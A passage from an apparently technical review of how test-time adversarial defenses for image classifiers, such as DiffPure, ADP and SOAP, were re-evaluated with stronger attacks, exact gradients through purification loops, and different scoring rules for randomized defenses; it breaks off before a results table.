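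SOAP's robust accuracy fell to 3.7%, compared with 0.0% for the static model inside it, so the defense does help on a few images. Its designers had presented it as competitive with adversarial training while needing much less compute to train, but at 3.7% it is not competitive. They had tested it against an attacker who knew about the defense, so secrecy or a naive threat model explains little of the failure. Their attack still missed nearly all the adversarial examples that the later one found.

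### A gain that depended on class scores: Anti-Adversaries

The Anti-Adversaries layer increases a classifier's confidence in the label it already predicts, so it does not move the boundary between classes. Yet when Alfarra and colleagues added it to five adversarially trained models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by an average of 19 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 points on CIFAR-100.

All four attacks in AutoAttack use gradients or class scores, and the added confidence makes both much less informative. The natural test is therefore an attack that uses neither.

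Croce and colleagues used RayS, a decision-based attack that uses only the final label. RayS picks a direction that moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, then measures how far the image can move that way before its label changes. It then reverses the direction for blocks of pixels and keeps a reversal if the label changes at a shorter distance. Under RayS, robust accuracy fell from the reported 79.2% to 66.6%, the same figure Croce and colleagues give for the static model.

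Perturbations transferred from the static model lowered the defended model's accuracy further, to 63.7%. The two models nearly always agree on the label, so those perturbations should also fool the static model, which would make 66.6% too high for both. This doesn't show that the defense works, but the static model's entry in this row should not be read as a careful estimate of its robustness.

Before the re-evaluation, Alfarra and colleagues argued that the worst case may be uninteresting for real deployments, and that many commercial services let outsiders query a model without seeing inside it. If two classifiers are equally robust in the worst case, they would prefer the one that better withstands black-box attacks. They also acknowledged that, in the worst case, their layer is only as robust as the static model.

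They support this view with a theorem about SimBA, a simple black-box attack. SimBA tries a step of size ε in some direction and in its opposite, and keeps whichever raises the loss more. (Here ε is the size of a single step rather than the overall limit.) Now suppose that the defense takes one step along the same direction with size (1 − c)ε, where c is below 1. If c is one half, the defense cancels half of each of the attacker's steps. The theorem gives the ratio between the queries needed against the defended classifier and against the bare one:

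$$G(c) = \frac{\frac{\rho}{n} - \frac{L\varepsilon}{2}}{\left(\frac{\rho}{n} - \frac{L\varepsilon}{2}c\right)c}$$

n is the number of pixel values, ρ is the precision the attack must reach, and L limits how fast the gradient can change. When the steps are very small, the terms with L hardly matter and the ratio is close to 1/c, so a c of one half roughly doubles the number of queries. If c is zero or negative, the defense cancels the whole step and SimBA never succeeds.

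The theorem assumes that the attacker follows the loss. An attacker who sees only labels does not follow the loss, and the layer does not change the labels. All three black-box attacks in the designers' experiments (Bandits, NES and Square Attack) use class scores. The practical argument for Anti-Adversaries therefore holds, if at all, only for a service that publishes its scores, and even then an attacker could switch to a label-only attack such as RayS. That attacker may need more queries, which could help the service's operator, but less than an increase in robust accuracy would.

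### Direct gradients and 200 runs per step: ADP

ADP purifies images with a score network, which is trained to estimate the direction from a noisy image back towards a clean one. ADP adds noise to the incoming image and then takes a series of steps in the estimated direction. The classifier is not robust on its own, so all of the reported 69.71% had to come from the purification.

An attacker has to handle both the purification's long chain of steps and its random noise. Croce and colleagues computed gradients directly through the purification instead of replacing it with a simple substitute. They averaged them over 200 runs at each step of the attack, ten times as many as AutoAttack's variant for randomized models uses. Robust accuracy fell to 33.7%.

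In the re-evaluation, ADP gained 33.7 points over its static model, while the other three defenses with a weak static model gained between 3.7 and 5.6. Even so, adversarial training gives more robustness. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 retains 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack with a single pass through the classifier per image, and it now ranks far below the top of the leaderboard.

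The attack on ADP took unusual effort. The method of Qian and colleagues had the largest drop in the study, with robust accuracy falling from 65.1% to 12.6%, and this took only APGD, a standard attack, run on the complete defense without BPDA or EoT. Difficult gradients therefore can't explain all the inflated figures.

### No gain over a robust static model, and no single best attack

None of the five defenses built on a robust static model improved on that model. Anti-Adversaries matched its static model under RayS, and the other four scored 1.0 to 5.5 points below theirs. All the test-time defenses in the study also slowed prediction, some by orders of magnitude.

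For four of the five, the claimed gain had been only 2.7 to 4.4 points above the figure that Croce and colleagues give for the static model. An attack that misses one adversarial example in every 25 images is enough to produce a gain of that size. Evaluators of static models can usually tolerate an error of a few points because it rarely changes their conclusions, but here it determines whether the defense appears to work at all.

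A defense can make a robust model worse, probably because it gives the attacker something new to manipulate. A perturbation within the attacker's limit may be too weak to fool the static model directly but still strong enough to steer the purifier, whose own changes to the input need not stay within that limit. AID-Purifier caused the largest drop, from 49.3% accuracy under attack for the static model alone to 43.8% with the defense.

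The most effective attack varied by defense, with seven different entries in the table for nine defenses. Some of the differences follow from how the defenses work. Perturbations from the static model are a natural choice against SODEF, which adds a component with bad gradients to a network with good ones, but a poor choice against a purifier like SOAP, which is designed to remove perturbations aimed at the bare classifier. Averaging over 200 runs is necessary for a defense as noisy as ADP but wastes computation on a deterministic one.

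Still, the evidence for this finding is less systematic than it looks in the table. Croce and colleagues chose techniques to suit each defense and did not run every attack on every defense, so the last column gives the best attack they tried on each one. A single combination of transfer, direct gradients, BPDA, EoT and label-only attacks might have come close to the lowest figure in most rows, though it would have taken a great deal of computation. The averaging over SOAP's intermediate images would be the hardest part to include in advance, because it depends on the details of one purifier.

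Choosing an attack after seeing what works is legitimate when the aim is to refute a claim, since one successful attack is enough. It is less useful for comparing defenses. If an expert spends a week attacking one defense and an afternoon attacking another, part of the difference between their results comes from the difference in effort.

### The designers' responses and the limits of nine cases

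None of the nine teams seems to have published a formal reply. The nearest thing to a defense of any of the nine methods is Alfarra and colleagues' argument for black-box robustness, which came before the re-evaluation. Croce and colleagues thank the defenses' designers for answering questions, so relations were evidently cooperative. Kang and colleagues' code page for SODEF lists the original 57.76% and 71.28%, along with both results from transferred AutoAttack, but does not mention the re-evaluation. Someone reading that page would conclude that SODEF improves both networks, whereas RobustBench shows the lower figure first.

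The re-measured figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, like all results from real attacks, so the study is much better at refuting robustness claims than at measuring robustness. It shows that SOAP's true robust accuracy is at most about 3.7% on the images tested, but not that ADP's is close to 33.7%. It also doesn't strictly prove that SODEF weakens its static model, because further attacks could lower the figures for both. This is less of a concern for the static models, given AutoAttack's good record on ordinary networks.

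Nine defenses are also a small and dated sample. Croce and colleagues chose them for variety rather than at random, so the failure of all nine is weak evidence of what proportion of test-time defenses would fail. All nine classify small images under an ℓ∞ limit, and the study doesn't establish how they would do on larger photographs or against other kinds of change. The sample includes no diffusion-based purification of the kind DiffPure introduced that same year, although ADP is closely related.

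Croce and colleagues describe their results as disappointing but still call adaptive test-time defenses a promising line of research. The study can't show that the approach itself is hopeless.

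## Computing gradients through a defense that runs many steps

DiffPure, published in 2022, has become the usual test case for attacks on purifiers. Its measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has fallen from about 71% to about 42% under the same ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, with no change to the defense. Much of the drop came from better ways of computing the attacker's gradient.

### Why a purification loop is hard to differentiate

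DiffPure adds noise to the incoming image x and then removes it in T small steps, 100 of them on CIFAR-10:

$$x_T = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon, \qquad x_{t-1} = D(x_t, z_t)$$

Here ε is random noise, and α sets how much of the image remains. With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.9, and the noise in a typical pixel value is about five times the attacker's limit. D is one denoising step. It uses a neural network to estimate which direction leads to a cleaner image, moves the image slightly that way, and adds a little fresh noise z_t. The classifier then labels the last image, x_0.

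An attacker needs to know how the classifier's loss L changes with every pixel value of x. The chain rule gives the answer as a product with one factor for each step:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_0}\cdot\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_1}\cdot\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial x_2}\cdots\frac{\partial x_{T-1}}{\partial x_T}\cdot\sqrt{\alpha}$$

Each factor describes how a small change in the input to one denoising step changes that step's output. Backpropagation starts at the loss and multiplies the gradient by one factor at a time.

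To apply a factor, the software needs the internal results of every network layer that ran in that step. It normally keeps all of them from the forward pass, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023; not the Kang and Song behind SODEF) compared its method with an older one that stores everything. The older method could not reach 30 steps on the graphics processor they used when working on 16 images at once.

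The product can also become extremely small or large. Over 100 steps, scaling the gradient by 0.95 at each step would leave only 0.6% of it, while scaling it by 1.05 would increase it about 130-fold. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so uniform shrinking does no harm until the values round to zero. Uneven shrinking is worse because rounding errors can then change the signs.

Some steps have no useful derivative, such as the rounding in JPEG compression, which some defenses use to purify inputs. DiffPure has no such step, so in principle an attacker can compute its gradient exactly.

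### BPDA, the adjoint method and shorter loops

BPDA with the identity replaces every denoising factor in the product with 1, as if purification left the image unchanged. This was enough against PixelDefend, but it barely affects DiffPure. When Du, Hill and Cai (2026) combined it with EoT over 20 runs in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, DiffPure still classified 86.08% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 93.72% of unaltered ones.

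Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, explain the failure by comparing what different purifiers do to a clean image. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change it, so the identity function approximates them fairly well. Diffusion-based purifiers change much of the image's structure. In their tests on larger photographs, BPDA succeeded on 81.8% of images against a noise-and-blur filter but on 15.8% against DiffPure.

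Nie and colleagues, who designed DiffPure, used the adjoint method to compute gradients through it. This method treats purification as a continuous process described by a differential equation, and obtains the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction. The solver reconstructs the intermediate images as it goes, so the attacker does not have to store the whole calculation. According to Kang and colleagues, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy with this method.

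The adjoint method is exact in theory, but Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, point out that in practice it depends on how well the numerical solver performs. If the reconstructed images contain small errors, the method computes the gradient of a slightly different calculation. Their cleanest evidence comes from SODEF, which involves no randomness. Its designers obtained their 57.76% under AutoAttack with the adjoint method. Lee and Kim ran AutoAttack with ordinary backpropagation through the solver's steps and got 49.28%, which is more than four points below the static model and below the 52.2% from Croce and colleagues' transfer attack.

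Ordinary backpropagation through DiffPure ran out of memory, so Lee and Kim proposed computing the gradient through a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. An attacker might replace 100 steps with 10, which fit in memory. The resulting gradient is exact for the surrogate but only approximate for the full defense. The attacker uses it to construct an adversarial image, then tests that image on the full defense.

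With PGD and EoT, the surrogate lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% for the adjoint method. The difference was larger for GDMP, a related purifier that steers the denoising towards the incoming image. GDMP's robust accuracy was 24.06% under the surrogate, compared with 75.59% under BPDA.

Lee and Kim also found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD with EoT against these random defenses. Under AutoAttack, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy and ADP, one of the nine defenses in the 2022 study, kept 59.53%. Under PGD with EoT, ADP fell to 33.48%, close to the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues had measured. AutoAttack may be weaker partly because it keeps an image after the defense fails on it once by chance. Its rule for choosing step sizes is probably not the cause, because Du and colleagues got similar results from PGD and APGD when both averaged gradients over 20 runs.

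Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EoT and direct backpropagation through the whole defense. If that takes too much memory, they recommend using a surrogate rather than the adjoint method.

### Exact gradients by recomputation

Gradient checkpointing makes direct backpropagation possible by recomputing the network's activations instead of storing them. On the forward pass, the attacker saves only the images x_100 to x_0 and the noise added at each step, and discards the activations, which take up most of the memory.

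The backward pass starts at the classifier, which supplies ∂L/∂x_0. The attacker loads x_1 with its saved noise, runs the last denoising step again and so recovers the internal results for that step alone. These are enough to multiply the gradient by ∂x_0/∂x_1. The attacker then frees the memory, loads x_2 and does the same for the step before, continuing until the gradient reaches x_100. In general, each stage computes

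$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial D(x_t, z_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Every rerun uses the same image and noise as the forward pass, so the result is the true gradient up to rounding. The saved images and noise grow with the number of steps, although the literature describes memory use as constant. For 100 steps on a CIFAR-10 image, they amount to only about 600,000 numbers. Together, the reruns add a second forward pass. Du and colleagues measured constant memory use and about twice the running time on a purifier with up to 1,500 steps. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps on the same purifier.

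Kang and colleagues had already published the same recursion in 2023 under the name segment-wise forwarding-backwarding. Their attack, DiffAttack, also adds a second loss because they expected the classifier's gradient to vanish on its way through so many layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dev}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dev}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\,w(t)\,\mathbb{E}\,d(x_t, x'_t)\right]$$

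The first part of DiffAttack's loss is the usual classification loss. The second measures the distance d between x_t, the image at noise level t while DiffPure is adding noise, and x'_t, the image at the same level while DiffPure is removing noise. The weight w(t) sets how much each level counts. By raising this distance, the attacker makes DiffPure reconstruct the image badly. The second part is computed at many points along the chain, so some of the gradient passes back through fewer steps. DiffAttack lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%.

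Du and colleagues deny that DiffAttack uses full gradients. They object that it optimises a mixed loss instead of the classification loss alone, but that is a choice of objective, and the gradient of a mixed loss can still be exact. Their more serious objection is that the code, as they read it, still relies on the adjoint method for continuous purifiers such as DiffPure, despite the recursion described in the paper. If they are right, DiffAttack's success in 2023 was due less to accurate gradients than the paper suggests.

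Fears of vanishing gradients in DiffPure now look exaggerated. Du and colleagues built a stronger attack than DiffAttack using only the ordinary classification loss. The main obstacles seem to have been memory use and the approximations people adopted to reduce it.

Other researchers studying diffusion-based purifiers have since adopted checkpointing. Du and colleagues list several teams that have strengthened attacks through checkpointing or better use of gradients, including Li, Sun and colleagues, who proposed the purifier ADBM in 2024.

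### DiffPure's robust accuracy from 2022 to 2026

Du and colleagues reran most of the earlier methods themselves, which makes comparison easier. They saved the attacked images and then tested each one in two ways, with a single purification and with the classifier's outputs averaged over 50 purifications:

| Gradient method | Earlier figure | Du and colleagues, 1 purification | Du and colleagues, 50 purifications |
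|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA with the identity | 81.45% (Lee and Kim) | 80.39% | 86.08% |
| Adjoint method | 70.64% (DiffPure's designers) | 88.33% | 91.67% |
| DiffAttack | 46.88% (Kang and colleagues) | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| Surrogate process | 46.84% (Lee and Kim) | 50.39% | 50.59% |
| Exact gradient, APGD | none | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| Exact gradient, PGD | none | 43.53% | 41.76% |

The tables in the MEFA paper are the better source for the last two rows, because its text swaps the two attacks, attributing 42.75% to PGD and 41.76% to APGD. The rest of the paper agrees with the tables, since it describes PGD as the attack in every experiment except the one that produced 42.75%. The two figures differ by only one percentage point, so the error affects no conclusion.

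How much exact gradients add depends on whether one uses the earlier figures or Du and colleagues' measurements. In the earlier figures, DiffAttack and the surrogate had already lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 47% in 2023, and exact gradients lowered it by only another five points. In Du and colleagues' measurements, exact gradients beat DiffAttack by 19 points and the surrogate by eight or nine. They attribute DiffAttack's worse result in their rerun to scoring, because the earlier evaluation counted an image as broken after one unlucky purification, which makes an attack look stronger.

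The choice of test images might explain why DiffPure's designers, DiffAttack and MEFA reported different results. The classifier doesn't explain it, because all three used a WideResNet-28-10. Du and colleagues drew 510 images at random, and Lee and Kim used a fixed set of 512. DiffAttack's six CIFAR-10 figures for this kind of purifier are all exact multiples of 1/64, so its test set may have been as small as 64 images. With 64 images, sampling alone would give a standard error of about six points, which is more than the gap between 46.88% and 42.75%.

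One of Du and colleagues' results shows how much the choice of images matters. When they repeated the exact-gradient PGD attack three times on only 60 images, DiffPure's accuracy averaged 56.67% over 50 purifications, 15 percentage points higher than on all 510 images.

Their adjoint figures need particular caution. They give the sample size as 100 images, which cannot produce a score of 88.33%, while all the percentages in that row fit 60 images. The adjoint method also appears weaker than BPDA here, although Kang and colleagues and Lee and Kim both found it stronger. The rerun supports the view that the adjoint method is unreliable but provides little evidence of how unreliable it is.

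The surrogate comparison is also flawed. In that rerun, the defense classified 87.06% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.33% in the exact-gradient run. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the surrogate's shorter denoising, so they seem to have evaluated a slightly different defense.

The version of the diffusion model also matters. DiffPure removes noise by solving a continuous equation numerically, while a purifier from Blau and colleagues uses a model with discrete steps. Du and colleagues measured 35.29% for the discrete version using exact gradients and APGD. Kang and colleagues had reported 54.69% for it, which readers could easily confuse with the same paper's result for DiffPure.

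### Errors in gradients that were meant to be exact

An attack can use the correct gradient formula and still compute the wrong gradient. In *DiffBreak* (2024, later presented at NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu identified five problems in earlier attacks that used checkpointing. Their corrected software lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05% with only ten attack steps and a single purification. The lowest comparable figure they found in earlier work was 62.11%, from Yiming Liu and colleagues.

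One easily missed problem is a rounding difference. A widely used library for solving the differential equations in diffusion purification converts the starting time into its own number format before counting down. If the checkpointing code doesn't make the same conversion, the denoising network receives a slightly different time on the rerun than on the original run. Kassis and colleagues measured the effect on one CIFAR-10 image. For purifications less than a third as long as DiffPure's, the error exceeded 90% of the size of the true gradient, and at full length it reached 100%. They infer from the library's popularity that several earlier attacks had this fault.

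Purifiers such as GDMP pose another problem. At every step, GDMP compares the partly denoised image with the original input and adjusts the image to reduce the distance between them. The input therefore affects the result through both the noisy starting image and these comparisons, but earlier attacks computed gradients only through the starting image. GDMP computes each adjustment from a gradient, so the attacker has to differentiate that gradient, and standard software discards the information needed for this unless the user chooses to keep it. In a test on one image, the resulting error grew to more than 10,000 times the size of the true gradient.

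MimicDiffusion, a defense from 2024, depends entirely on the second route because it starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. An attack that ignores the guidance therefore has no meaningful gradient. The original paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy. When Kassis and colleagues included the guidance in the gradient, they measured 25.78%, even with each image purified 128 times and the prediction decided by majority vote.

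The third problem was in the code for DiffHammer, an attack that was supposed to use Lee and Kim's surrogate. The code ran the full loop forwards, then used the images saved from that loop to compute derivatives for the larger steps of the short loop, so the result was not the gradient of either loop.

The remaining two problems concern randomness. Earlier attacks usually averaged each gradient over only 10 to 20 purifications, but Kassis and colleagues found that the average kept getting steadier up to about 64. Some attacks also failed to reproduce the original noise on the rerun. This hardly matters for DiffPure, because the added noise drops out of the derivative, but it can make the gradient wrong when a purifier's guidance is random. The graphics processor can also choose a different method for the same calculation, but this changed the gradient by less than one part in 10,000.

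Kassis and colleagues tested the corrections by rerunning two published attacks on DiffPure with a larger classifier, a WideResNet-70-16. They counted an image as broken if any of ten purifications failed. With the corrections, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 33.79% to 15.63% under DiffAttack and from 22.66% to 10.16% under DiffHammer. It also fell from 36.91% to 17.19% under a plain full-gradient attack, but that drop may not be due to the corrections alone, because the earlier run used PGD and the new one used AutoAttack.

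BPDA left 32.81% accuracy in the same test, so this crude substitute beat the earlier full-gradient attack. An evaluator who reports exact gradients but cannot beat BPDA should therefore suspect a bug before concluding that the defense is robust.

Kassis and colleagues also conclude that special losses like DiffAttack's are unnecessary, reasoning that an attacker with accurate gradients already steers the diffusion model because the perturbation influences what the model samples at every step. Their results mostly support this. With corrected gradients and a majority vote over ten purifications, DiffAttack and the standard attack both left DiffPure at 39.45%. DiffAttack was slightly stronger against GDMP but more than nine points weaker on ImageNet with a different classifier. With 256 test images, the small advantage on GDMP could be due to chance.

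### The 6.08% for an energy-based defense

The most dramatic number in the MEFA paper is 6.08%, for a defense built on an energy-based model. Such a model assigns every image an energy U, which is low for images that look natural. The purifier takes 1,500 steps that lead downhill in energy, each with added noise:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x_k) + \eta z_k$$

Du and colleagues compare 6.08% with the 54.90% that *Stochastic Security* reported for this kind of defense in 2020. (Hill worked on both papers.) But the 6.08% is for a new model, which they trained with the same structure but a smoother activation function, the simple operation that a network applies between layers.

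They needed the smoother function because of the derivative of a single step:

$$\frac{\partial x_{k+1}}{\partial x_k} = I - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(x_k)$$

The original network uses leaky ReLU, which is two straight lines that meet at zero. An energy function built from such pieces has no curvature except at the joins, so its second derivative ∇²U is zero almost everywhere. Each factor in the chain is then the identity I, and the exact gradient is the same as the one from BPDA. This gradient is correct at almost every point but does not account for the changes in the purifier's direction at the joins, and checkpointing cannot improve on it.

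The fair comparison is between the two attacks on the smooth version, which keeps 49.80% accuracy under BPDA and 6.08% under exact gradients. This gap is strong evidence that BPDA can badly overestimate a defense's robustness, but it does not establish how robust the original is. Du and colleagues measured 53.5% accuracy for the original under BPDA. The two networks have the same structure, so an attacker could try perturbations from the smooth version on the original.

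### A surrogate attack and a new defense from 2026

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues tested how well an attack can work without gradients from the target. Their attack, PGDTransfer, runs ordinary PGD with EoT through a diffusion purifier that takes only three denoising steps. They used the resulting images unchanged against eight other purifiers, all placed in front of the same undefended ResNet-50. The photographs resembled those in ImageNet, and the ℓ∞ limit was 4/255.

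Against DiffPure, PGDTransfer succeeded on 63.6% of images, compared with 60.0% for DiffAttack, 53.0% for DiffBreak's attack and 47.2% for DiffHammer. PGDTransfer's average success rate was 80.4% across eight purifiers and the classifier without a purifier, and about 79.5% across the purifiers alone.

Wang and colleagues ran all the tailored attacks through the same three-step surrogate. None of them could use the target's own gradient, so the result does not show that a simple surrogate beats exact gradients. DiffBreak's figure is also hard to compare because its attack was subject to a limit on perceived similarity instead of the ℓ∞ limit. The result does agree with Kassis and colleagues' finding that extra losses add little.

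The surrogate also has to resemble the target. Perturbations computed through a simple blur fooled DiffPure on fewer than 8% of images. A short diffusion loop gives evaluators a check that takes little compute and does not depend on complicated gradient code. It also succeeded against JPEG compression on 82.2% of images.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, proposed a purifier that they say holds up under adaptive attack. TARO repeatedly moves the image towards a target, which it builds from denoised versions of the image at different noise levels. With two levels, the target is

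$$u = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

The coarse version u_c comes from strong noise, which removes more of the perturbation but also loses detail. The fine version u_f comes from weak noise, which keeps more of the perturbation and the detail. The strength γ controls how much fine detail is added back, and values above 1 exaggerate that detail.

TARO is easy to evaluate wrongly. When it updates the image, its code treats the target as a constant to save computation, although the target was computed from the image. For an ordinary gradient step of size s, the true derivative of one update is

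$$\frac{\partial x_{i+1}}{\partial x_i} = (1-2s)\,I + 2s\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_i}$$

If the attacker's software also treats the target as constant, the second term disappears and leaves a multiple of the identity, so the attack becomes BPDA without the evaluator noticing. Wesego and Rooshenas warn about this kind of error and keep the inner loop visible to the attacker in their own tests. They report better ℓ∞ robustness than earlier purifiers under PGD, BPDA and AutoAttack, each with EoT, and under DiffBreak. They concede that the basic version of their defense has more trouble with ℓ2 attacks.

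Their evaluation is more careful than most, but the designers chose and ran the attacks themselves. SODEF's and SOAP's designers also tested their defenses against informed attackers, but later attacks overturned their results. An attack by another team, using independently written gradient code, would be much stronger evidence.

### Exact gradients as a standard requirement

Exact gradients could now be a standard requirement for any defense that consists of a fixed sequence of differentiable steps. Checkpointing lets the computation fit in memory, and the procedure is the same for every such defense. The requirement would remove a choice of gradient method that has shifted DiffPure's measured robustness by more than 20 points. Evaluation would still be slow, since Du and colleagues needed 18 minutes per image with exact gradients and about four with the surrogate.

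The requirement would have to include a test of the gradient code. Du and colleagues compared their gradients with those from ordinary backpropagation and found that they agreed to about one part in a million. But memory limits this comparison to shorter loops, and the clock error that Kassis and colleagues found grows with loop length, so the comparison could miss it. A useful second test would be to compare the exact-gradient attack with BPDA and a surrogate at full length, because the exact attack should normally succeed more often.

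Such a rule would not cover several kinds of defense. JPEG compression and other forms of rounding have no useful gradient. The original energy-based defense has one, but it works no better than BPDA. The derivative of SOAP's fixed-size pixel moves is zero almost everywhere. Even a correctly computed gradient can be too small to use against Anti-Adversaries. Evaluating these defenses still requires transfer attacks, label-only attacks or a substitute gradient designed for each one.

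## Scoring a defense whose answer changes from run to run

When a defense such as DiffPure labels the same image differently from run to run, robust accuracy has at least three reasonable meanings, and the resulting scores can differ by tens of percentage points for the same attacked images. Exact gradients help an evaluator find better adversarial images, but they don't determine which meaning to use.

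### Three scores for the same defense

Let p_i be the probability, over the defense's own noise, that it labels attacked image i correctly on a single run. With n test images and two classes, the three scores are:

$$A_{\text{single}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad A_{\text{majority}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[p_i > \tfrac{1}{2}\right], \qquad A_{N} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,N}$$

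Single-run accuracy is the expected share of images that the defense labels correctly when it runs once on each. Majority accuracy is the share of images that it labels correctly on most runs. Resubmission accuracy, A_N, is the expected share of images that it labels correctly on all N independent submissions.

Suppose that a test set has only two images, and that the defense is right with probability 0.8 on one and 0.4 on the other:

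| | Single run | Majority of many runs | Ten resubmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image with p = 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.107 |
| Image with p = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Score | 60% | 50% | 5.4% |

A defense's single-run score does not determine its score by majority vote or its score under ten resubmissions, where it must be right every time. A defense that is right 60% of the time on every image scores 60% on a single run, 100% by majority vote, and 0.6% under ten resubmissions. A defense that is always right on 60% of the images and always wrong on the rest scores 60% on all three.

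With more than two classes, the true label only has to be the most common answer to win the vote. On CIFAR-10, the vote can be correct for an image that the defense gets right in only 40% of runs, as long as the errors are spread over several wrong classes. An attacker therefore does better against a vote by pushing the errors towards one wrong class. Some evaluators average the class scores over many runs instead of counting votes, which gives more weight to runs in which the classifier is confident.

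Each score fits a different deployment. Single-run accuracy applies to a service that purifies each input once and gives the attacker one try. It also applies when an attacker sends many different images and cares only about the share that gets through. Majority accuracy applies to a service that purifies every input many times, which takes more computation. Resubmission accuracy applies to a service that purifies once but lets the attacker try again, when the attacker needs only one success.

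*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this last problem the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking until a parent gives in. The attacker resends the same image, so the retries need no gradients.

Voting reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If a defense is right on 60% of runs for some image and takes a vote over 51 runs, the vote is right about 93% of the time. If an attacker submits the image ten times, the vote is right all ten times only about 47% of the time. Lucas and colleagues observed the same effect in randomised smoothing. Even with 100 noisy copies per prediction, its accuracy fell as the attacker retried, while the accuracy of a version that reused the same noise for every prediction stayed constant.

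### Testing saved images with fresh noise

In the MEFA framework, Du and colleagues separate the attack from the scoring. The attack saves one altered image for each original, either the last one that PGD reached or the misclassified one with the highest loss that APGD found. A second program then purifies the saved image several times with fresh noise, averages the classifier's outputs and takes the highest class. Du and colleagues treat the random defense as an approximation of a fixed classifier F, whose output is the average over all possible purifications:

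$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[f(T(x))\right]$$

Testing saved images is much faster than attacking them again. For the energy-based defense, it took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for the standard evaluation.

Du and colleagues ran three trials on the same 60 CIFAR-10 images to see how much the result varied. With one purification per image, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 purifications per image, it was 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33%, and the standard deviation fell from 5.36 to 1.67 points. Three trials are too few to estimate a spread precisely, but 5.36 points is plausible. If every image had an even chance of being classified correctly, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 6.5 points.

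They chose 50 purifications to balance stability against compute on CIFAR-10, and they leave open whether that number suits other settings. An image may need many more if its average scores for the true class and a wrong class are nearly equal.

Averaging a defense's outputs over 50 runs reduces noise, but it also replaces the single-run score with something close to the majority score. The average share of correct labels across the same 50 runs gives a steadier estimate of single-run accuracy.

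DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88% by its designers' count, but when Du and colleagues reran the attack, they measured 55.49% with one purification and 61.57% with 50. They blame scoring that stops at the first error during the attack, which gives the defense another chance to fail at every step. A defense that is right 99% of the time at each of 100 steps would get through all of them only 37% of the time, although it would almost certainly label the final image correctly.

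This explanation is convincing in principle, but it may not account for the whole 14.69-point difference. Accuracy on unaltered images was also higher in the rerun (93.33% compared with 87.50%), which suggests that the two evaluations differed in other ways. The six-point difference between one purification and 50 is better evidence of the scoring rule's own effect.

### Why more runs can raise or lower the score

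In Du and colleagues' main experiments, more purifications mostly lowered robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit and raised it under the ℓ2 limit:

| Defense and limit | 1 purification | 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, ℓ∞ | 43.53% | 41.76% |
| DiffPure, ℓ2 | 70.00% | 77.65% |
| Discrete diffusion purifier, ℓ∞ | 41.56% | 35.48% |
| Discrete diffusion purifier, ℓ2 | 64.71% | 68.23% |
| Smooth energy-based defense, ℓ∞ | 8.43% | 6.08% |
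| Smooth energy-based defense, ℓ2 | 41.96% | 41.76% |

Averaging makes the defense's usual answer on each image more certain. An image that it gets right on 70% of runs becomes almost always right, and one that it gets right on 30% of runs usually becomes almost always wrong. The score therefore rises if the defense usually gets most of the uncertain images right. The ℓ∞ attacks in the table were strong enough to make it usually get most of them wrong, while the ℓ2 attacks on the two diffusion purifiers were not, so the type of limit is probably not the cause of the difference.

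The exceptions support this explanation. DiffAttack's images stay within the ℓ∞ limit, but DiffPure classified more than half of them correctly with one purification, and its score rose with 50 purifications. Its score also rose under the weak BPDA attack. The energy-based defense scored below 50% under the ℓ2 limit, and its score fell slightly.

A vote therefore tends to widen the gap between attacks. The gap between DiffAttack's images and those from exact gradients with APGD was about ten points with one purification and 19 points with 50. A paper that compares attacks by the averaged score will report a larger advantage for the stronger attack for the same images.

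### Counting a single failure as a success for the attacker

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue for the resubmission score in *DiffHammer*, using the example of a login system that blocks an account after a limited number of attempts. They run the defense ten times on each attacked image and report both the average accuracy over the runs and the "worst-case robustness", which is the share of images with no failure in any run.

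Kassis and colleagues also use worst-case robustness in *DiffBreak*, but they think a limit of ten is too generous to the defender because in many systems, such as spam or phishing filters, nothing stops an attacker from trying again. They call testing a single purification statistically invalid because it can't show how often the defense fails on a given image. They recommend that defenders take a majority vote, and they also measure robustness under that vote.

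The following results are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, a WideResNet-70-16 classifier and ten runs per image:

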